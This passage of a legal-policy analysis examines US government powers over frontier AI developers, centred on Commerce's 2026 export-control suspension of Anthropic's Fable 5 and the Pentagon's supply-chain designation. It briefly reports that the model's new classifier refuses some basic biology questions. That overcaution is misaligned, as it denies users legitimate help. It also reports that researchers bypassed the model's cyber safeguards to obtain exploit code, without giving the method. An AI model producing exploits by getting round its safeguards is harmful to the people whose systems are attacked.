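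The Accord gives the government no access to a model and no right to see an audit. It also does not specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test or what happens if the results are bad. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA.

Breaking a commitment has no legal consequence under the Accord itself, but it may under other law, so National Law Review perhaps goes too far in concluding that companies face none. The FTC regularly treats broken public promises as deceptive when they mislead consumers about something that matters to them, and a company that advertised its compliance while skipping the audits would risk FTC action. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable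 conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. A plaintiff injured by an unaudited model would probably cite the commitments to argue that the developer acted unreasonably.

### How voluntary the arrangements are

A developer can legally leave the Accord or refuse to join the framework. The consequences of refusing are harder to predict, because the agencies that ask for cooperation have other powers over the same companies. The Commerce Department tests models and also controls exports. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, buys models and can exclude a supplier. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to manage relations with the industry. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, but some of its members have considerable authority in their own jobs. HeadTopics' *Six AI Giants Self-Regulate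 in White House Agreement Under Trump* lists Andrew Ferguson of the FTC and Emil Michael of the Pentagon among its leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped design the testing framework, is also a member, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government's role in choosing early partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic's experience gives this warning a factual basis. Within a few months, the Pentagon threatened it with compulsion and labeled it a supply chain risk, and Commerce ordered it to cut off foreign users. These actions were not penalties for refusing a test, since Anthropic had agreed to testing in 2024. But any developer deciding whether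 to refuse would have seen that a dispute with the government can lead to such measures.

Some evidence supports the other side. Business Standard reported that the NSA kept working with Anthropic while Hegseth was trying to remove the company from the military, so the agencies do not always act together. Meta was not among the five developers with testing agreements when Trump signed the June order, yet it signed the Accord at the White House in September. Developers also have their own reasons to take part. The government knows things about foreign hackers that they do not, and a company about to release a dangerous model may welcome a second opinion.

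The arrangements are probably voluntary for a company that sells little to the government and expects no trouble over exports, but much less voluntary for one that depends on federal contracts. A court would be unlikely to treat that dependence alone as coercion. It would want evidence that an official had threatened a specific consequence for a specific refusal, and officials who understand this do not need to state the threat.

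## Export controls as a power to suspend a model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a released model off the market using the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a law about what Americans may send or show to foreigners. None of the powers to collect information would have let the department do this.

### What the Act controls

From 2001 to 2018, controls on civilian exports depended on a declared emergency, because the older export statute had lapsed and each President kept its regulations in force under IEEPA. The 2018 Act replaced that arrangement with a power that needs no declared emergency and has no expiry date. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this power to run the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly cover "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military uses.

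An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Exporting includes sending an item out of the country in any manner. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations call a deemed export. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the law treats the company as having sent the designs to China. Citizens, permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons.

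Most American products need no license for export to most countries. BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that do, and separately restricts exports to certain users and for certain uses, such as foreign weapons programs. The regulations generally do not cover software that its owner has made public without restricting its further distribution. A developer therefore usually needs no license to post a model's weights for anyone to download.

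### Letters to one company

BIS normally adds a restriction by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a license. Nvidia received one on August 26, 2022, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, and immediately needed licenses to send certain chips to China and Russia. BIS keeps the letters private, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that they often come before a public restriction. A public rule on chips followed Nvidia's letter six weeks later.

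Congress made these letters hard to contest. The Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that makes federal agencies publish draft rules for comment and lets courts set aside arbitrary or unexplained decisions. A company can still sue BIS for violating the Constitution or acting outside the statute, but it can't make the simpler argument that BIS gave no good reason. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. These penalties far exceed those in the Defense Production Act, so a company risks much more by ignoring a BIS letter and contesting it later.

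### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in the weeks before the launch the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them for thousands of hours.

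Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the bypass, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that were already known.

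The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, used a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute and found that he lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, well after the 90-minute deadline that Commerce had reportedly set.

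Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

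Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor looks fairly strong, although much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. It reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. According to CIO Dive, a coalition of cybersecurity experts also argued that less powerful models had the same problem. Anthropic also said the CAISI researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce suspended a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. The new classifier that Anthropic added as a fix blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of refusals on basic biology questions.

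### The provisions Lutnick cited

Commerce did not release the letter, but Bloomberg published a copy on June 16. Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* examines.

The first is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which requires Commerce to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, including by informing one person that a license is required, so Lutnick had a sound basis for using a letter. But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which the Act requires to include public comment. Commerce asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018, but it does not appear to have completed the process for frontier models. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act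 does not remove the comment requirement, because the export statute itself imposes it. Commerce also cannot use the section to control the "informational materials" that IEEPA protects.

The second provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Those services would want a model that finds software flaws, and their agents could easily evade a ban limited to users in China by signing up from another country. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign person, including a Canadian programmer at a legal software company. Mondaq calls a worldwide requirement on this basis "without precedent".

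Officials may have had another reason for choosing this provision. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that they were partly worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. A rule about foreign military intelligence fits that worry much better than it fits a bypass found by Amazon. However, the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised the issue.

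### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply only if there is an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only an answer comes back. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might claim to control: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit the statute best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would have restricted only the company's foreign employees, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to repair the safeguards.

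A model's answer can also count as technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. BIS already controls some technology for developing intrusion software, with exceptions for people who report vulnerabilities. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user such controlled information, Anthropic might well have exported it. But Lutnick's letter was about the models, and it did not identify any controlled item their answers would help build. It also blocked harmless uses, such as help with homework. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could defend a ban that broad only as a precaution against inadequate safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were adequate.

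If Commerce meant to control access itself, it contradicted its own guidance. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions are still on its website, and companies rely on them. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the technology, not merely give someone a chance to see it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument based on ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code.

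The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distill Fable 5 by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The laboratory would gain something valuable without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. But if object code does not count as a release just because it could be reverse engineered, it is hard to see why a chat should count as one just because the model could be distilled. And because distillation takes so many questions, the danger supports a limit on bulk use better than a ban on every foreign user.

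In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to the items it regulates. According to Mondaq, the bill suggests that BIS needs more authority. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt, and one house cannot settle what a 2018 law means. Still, the government's position looks weak overall. Commerce probably exceeded the 2018 law by barring ordinary foreign users, though it had a better case for restricting foreign employees who worked with the weights.

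The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for published software, since Fable 5 was so widely available. This seems less promising because Anthropic let the public use the model but never distributed it. A company can hardly argue both that its customers receive no part of a model and that it has published the model to them.

A narrower order might have had a sounder basis in 15 C.F.R. 744.6, which bars Americans from "supporting" the military intelligence operations of certain countries. Support includes performing a service and does not require an export. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes an argument that giving someone access to a model can count as support. BIS can send "is informed" letters under this rule too, so it could have told Anthropic to cut off particular users, though not the Canadian programmer.

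No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It argued that no export classification covered access to hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. On July 7, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion had dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the order.

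### How a rule about foreigners shut down a model for Americans

On paper, Lutnick's order left Americans alone, but Commerce kept it in force after Anthropic's shutdown had cut them off too.

The suspension then gave Commerce leverage over the model's design. The Act does not let officials order a company to change a product it sells to Americans, but they can withhold a license until the company does so. Anthropic added the new classifier to Fable 5 for all users, so Americans also got the stricter version. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Trump had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any mandatory licensing of frontier models.

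Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, prompt notice of serious bypasses and a "significant" allocation of computing power. It described the promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so outsiders can't tell how much of this resulted from the suspension. The day after the partial clearance, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials.

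Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to verify its users' citizenship or immigration status. An internet address would not have been enough, because it shows only roughly where someone is. Many people also reach Claude through other companies' products. Those companies might have had to check their own staff and contractors too, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

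Such nationality checks would hardly have changed whether the order was lawful, since foreign use would have been just as much an export without them. But they would have made the order much less powerful. Anthropic would still have lost foreign revenue and the help of foreign staff, but its American customers, including any criminals among them, would have kept access to the model. A developer that builds these checks now will have some protection against the next order of this kind, though it will have to ask its users for a lot of personal information.

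By June 26 Commerce was relying less on nationality. Its second letter exempted the foreign employees of the organizations on its list, so access to Mythos 5 depended mainly on whether the government had approved a person's employer. OpenAI had agreed to a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

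Officials could use the same leverage to weaken safeguards. A Commerce Secretary could hold up a license until a developer accepted the Pentagon's terms of use, even though those terms have nothing to do with foreigners. That would probably be an unlawful use of the Act, but if the Secretary gave no reasons, the developer would struggle to prove it.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration had taken a more conventional approach with the AI Diffusion Rule, published in its last week in office. The rule mainly restricted exports of advanced chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirement. It excluded models whose weights were public and closed models less powerful than the best public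 ones.

That rule avoided several of the problems with Lutnick's letter. It was public, set a numerical threshold for every developer and gave companies months to prepare. By excluding weaker closed models, BIS also accepted a version of the argument Anthropic made in June 2026, that restricting an ability achieves little if foreigners can get it elsewhere. But the rule would not have suspended Fable 5, because it controlled only copies of the weights. It could help to prevent foreigners from obtaining those copies, but not from using the model on Anthropic's servers.

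On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were to take effect, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". The Harvard essay treats the rule as rescinded, whereas Mondaq and Reddie describe it as unenforced. If the entry for model weights is still in the regulations, a later administration could enforce it without writing a new rule.

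### Speed without findings

The best argument for the June order is that officials had no other way to act so quickly. They had heard that a model available to hundreds of millions of people might help hackers, and no agency had a clear power to recall it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant for. A public hearing about a working bypass could also have taught attackers how to use it. The order was also easy to undo, since Commerce only needed to send another letter.

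The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good objection to controls on weights already on the internet. But the developer's servers are a very effective chokepoint for a hosted model, which is why the June order took effect within hours.

Urgency does not explain why Lutnick gave Anthropic no findings to answer, or why Commerce published none after Anthropic had fixed the problem. Anthropic said that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop new releases. Without findings, other developers cannot know whether Commerce applied that standard or rule out that it was punishing Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon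 had been right to drop the company. Hoefer worries that decisions like this one could gradually accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody has proposed or opened to comment.

Anthropic objected more to the process than to the government having the power to suspend a model. Earlier that month its chief executive, Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favoritism. After the order, the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company under suspension has an obvious interest in more process, but Amodei had taken this position before the letter arrived.

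Commerce could provide some of this without a new statute. Mondaq points to 0Y521, a holding category on the control list that BIS can use while it decides how to classify a new technology. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyze geospatial images. With an entry for frontier models, every developer would know which abilities require a license. But the entry would apply only to exports, so Commerce could suspend a model for Americans only if the developer could not tell them apart from foreigners.

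## Purchasing power and exclusion from government supply

The government needs a statute that covers its order when it regulates a developer, as Commerce did in June, but it mostly needs money and a contract when it buys from one. In Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co. (1940), a case about minimum wages at steel companies that sold to the government, the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private business, may choose whom it deals with and set the terms. A developer can decline the contract if it dislikes the terms.

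Those terms can cover how a model behaves. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". No statute lets him impose those standards on chatbots sold to the public.

### The "any lawful use" clause

Hegseth used this purchasing power against safeguards when he required the "any lawful use" clause in the Pentagon's AI contracts. Talks with Anthropic about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had begun the previous fall. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He repeatedly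 offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The clause by itself would have changed only the contract, not the model. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security agencies, and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on that use.

Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act or to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, although the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. On February 27, about an hour after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that made Army uniforms from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

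### Two supply chain statutes

Neither announcement cited a statute, but on March 3 Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes. Congress enacted the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that the globalization of the technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier, but they define the risk differently.

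| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Defense Secretary or a service secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
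| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two, plus an urgent national security interest if the agency wants to act before hearing from the company |
| Warning to the company | None required in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, which an urgency finding can postpone |
| What it allows | Excluding a supplier from national security systems | Excluding a supplier of information technology from the agency's purchases, including for ordinary systems |
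| Where the company sues | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

Officials must also notify congressional committees under either law. Neither law lets an agency order the supplier to change its product.

### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California heard the challenge to section 3252 and the two announcements. On March 26 she blocked all three measures while the case went on. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her as calling the government's reading of the statute "Orwellian" because it would let officials brand an American company a potential adversary. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by lawful means.

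Lin's final ruling, on August 27, favored Anthropic on almost every issue. She held that the company did not meet section 3252's definition, because an American company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. The government conceded procedural errors, and its record did not show which less intrusive measures, if any, Hegseth had considered.

By then, Anthropic had largely refuted the government's evidence. The government had based its rationale on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The model does not change by itself, and replacing it means training a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test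 before use. The government backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

That left distrust of Anthropic, which Michael's memorandum tied to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also held that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

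Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic failed because no statute authorized it. Lin also ruled against most of the agencies that had followed Trump's order, under a law that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### What "manipulate" means

Lin's rulings did not restore the Pentagon's use of Claude, because she had no jurisdiction over the section 4713 designation. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against court management of military AI supply during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2-1 (No. 26-1049), in an opinion by Judge Gregory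 Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined.

The case depended on the words "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that they cover only hostile acts because they end a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Katsas gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which controls how it operates, so in his view the manipulation was a "certainty" and not just a risk. He did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports, but he thought the statute depended on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Section 3252 differed because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility, and Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found none.

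MeriTalk quotes his main practical concern, that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system, even if it never intends sabotage.

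That is a good reason not to buy Claude for a weapon, but it is less convincing as a reading of the statute. If "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, Congress had no need to mention sabotage or malicious functions, since both are ways of controlling a product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued similarly in her dissent. She read the phrase to cover only subversive acts carried out by deception, and she thought Congress had been worried about foreign saboteurs. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

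The majority's definition also covers ordinary products. The National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that can send out updates could "manipulate" its program. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, likewise objects that the definition covers openly negotiated license terms.

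The facts supporting the majority were thin too. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but every competing model is also a black box. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals that it had since fixed. The refusals described in Lin's ruling occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Katsas upheld the designation largely because he deferred heavily to the department on national security.

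Katsas rejected Anthropic's other arguments more briefly. Anthropic said that only ending the contract would have been less intrusive, because it would not have labeled the company a security threat. Katsas answered that ending it for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and he noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. He also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. He thought prompt notice and a chance to object afterward satisfied due process when the department needed to act quickly. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its speech. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits.

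### Conflicting rulings and a pending petition

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, but their findings on speech are hard to reconcile because the same official issued both designations on the same day over the same dispute. Lin emphasized what the Pentagon wrote about Anthropic's public statements, while Katsas emphasized how long the Pentagon had tolerated them.

Each account seems partly right. Anthropic's refusal of the clause is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from doing any business with the company, or why he announced this on social media before his staff had made the required findings. Only Lin was reviewing that broader ban. The courts disagree on the harder question of whether the same anger also improperly influenced the narrower exclusion.

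On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth bypassed the notice and response that section 4713 requires, a failing the majority had treated as harmless.

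The government opposed the petition on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an argument they could use. In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

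### From refusing a product to changing it

The courts agree that the Pentagon may decline a model because it dislikes the safeguards. Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier, but she objected to the punishment that came with the choice. Neither court said that the government could make Anthropic remove the safeguards, and Anthropic did not have to accept the clause even though it lost in Washington.

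The difference is less clear when other companies must also drop the product. The exclusion reaches them mainly through a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, which bars contractors from supplying or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". They may still use Claude for other work. But The National Law Review notes that the clause leaves awkward cases, such as an accounting tool that runs on Claude and indirectly supports a defense contract. It adds that some contractors may find it easier to drop Anthropic altogether. If enough of them do, the lawful exclusion will have much the same effect as the boycott that Lin struck down.

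Anthropic told the court that more than a hundred business customers had raised concerns. It estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients. Anthropic made these estimates as the plaintiff and based them on the broader ban. Its valuation suggests it could afford to keep its safeguards. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defense contractors might have to choose between its safeguards and its business, even though no official had ordered it to change anything.

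Courts sometimes treat a purchasing policy as regulation. In Chamber of Commerce v. Reich (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order barring federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The court held that the order regulated labor relations and conflicted with a federal statute that allowed employers to hire permanent replacements. Anthropic would have trouble relying on the case, because no federal statute protects a developer's right to keep its safeguards, and the Pentagon was objecting to limits on its own use of the model. A developer would have a stronger argument if an agency excluded it over safeguards in a version the government did not buy.

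### Buying only tested models

The government can also make further safety measures a condition of its purchases. Anthropic had to pass security reviews before agencies could use Claude, including an 18-month vetting for classified work, and the Pentagon already tests how each new Claude model responds to realistic tasks. An agency could add tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or whether outsiders can hijack it. These conditions would have more force than the White House Accord because a supplier that falsely certified its results could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

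A President who wanted such tests in every agency's contracts would probably rely on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets him set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit allowed President Carter to use it to make large contractors follow wage and price guidelines. When President Biden used it to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees, three appeals courts upheld orders blocking the rule, though a fourth disagreed. Testing a model that an agency is about to use is clearly connected to purchasing, but requiring suppliers to also test every model they sell to the public looks more like the vaccine rule.

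Section 4713 could also support stricter safeguards. "Any person" includes an outsider who gets past a model's safeguards with carefully written prompts, and that outsider may well be the kind of hostile, deceptive actor Henderson thought Congress had in mind. An agency could therefore have a stronger legal basis for excluding a model with weak safeguards than Hegseth had for excluding Claude. But if Katsas's reading stands, a later Defense Secretary could exclude developers for refusing either too little or too much.

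Purchase conditions protect the government more than the public, because a developer can build a separate version of its model for official use, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Like other procurement rules, the bill would not cover a developer that sells nothing to the government, however dangerous its model.

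## How far courts defer to the government

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic largely because it deferred to the military. In California, Judge Lin examined the same officials' reasons more closely and ruled against them. Deference is the weight a court gives to the government's view, and it varies with what the court is deciding: what a statute means, whether the facts justify an order, or whether judges may review the order at all. Courts now defer very little on the meaning of statutes but still defer heavily on the facts of a security threat.

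### What the statute means

For forty years, Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984) gave agencies an advantage in disputes over what a statute meant. The Supreme Court had to decide whether "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act could mean a whole factory or had to mean each piece of equipment in it, and it set out a two-step test. If Congress had directly answered the question, the court applied that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the law differently.

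The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge by herring fishing companies to a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that many ambiguities are unintentional, so they don't show that Congress wanted the agency to resolve them, and that deference makes the least sense when an agency is interpreting the limits of its own power. Justice Kagan, who later dissented, used AI as an example at oral argument. She thought Congress would know that any AI law it passed would have gaps it could not foresee, and would want experts rather than judges to fill them.

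An agency's reading can still persuade a court if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. The Commerce Department's reading would be less persuasive in any new dispute over Fable 5, because the department's June order contradicted its published opinions on cloud software.

Congress can also give officials discretion, which courts must then respect. Judges decide the limits of that discretion and check that officials reasoned properly within them. Roberts gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that leave such discretion, which matters because the Defense Production Act repeatedly uses the phrase "necessary or appropriate". But in Michigan v. EPA (2015), the Court held that a power to regulate power plants when "appropriate and necessary" did not let the agency ignore cost. Wide discretion over when to allocate supplies also does not give a President similar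 discretion over what "allocate" means.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, the Congressional Research Service expected the ruling to matter most in the lower courts, because the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016. A developer would normally begin its lawsuit in a lower court.

The old deference seems unlikely to survive even where the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply. The government might argue that it does, because the President is not an "agency" under the Act and Congress exempted most export control decisions from it. But when the Supreme Court rejected Trump's tariffs and, two months earlier, his deployment of the National Guard in Illinois, it interpreted the statutes for itself without relying on the Act.

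### Major questions

The major questions doctrine makes the government's task harder still, because a plausible reading of the statute is no longer enough. Roberts, writing for three justices of the U.S. Supreme Court in the tariff case, drew on several signs that a claimed power needs clear authorization:

- The stakes are very high. The Court had earlier rejected a plan to cancel $430 billion in student loans and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.
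- The power is new, since no earlier President had found it in the statute.
- The words are too modest for the power. In the student loan case, the government relied on permission to "waive or modify" rules.
- Congress normally grants this kind of power openly and with limits.

Roberts did not turn these into a formula. The Daily Signal criticizes the lines between major and minor questions as "hardly crystalline". A developer could not be sure in advance whether an AI order would raise a major question.

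Justice Kavanaugh thinks the doctrine should not apply to national security, a view he gave in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That case concerned fees on phone bills that subsidize service for people who would otherwise lack it. The Court upheld the fees 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that Congress usually wants the President to have flexibility in protecting the country, and writes explicit limits when it does not. He added that the President also has some constitutional power in this area. No other justice joined his opinion, and the Court did not need to decide whether the doctrine applies to national security.

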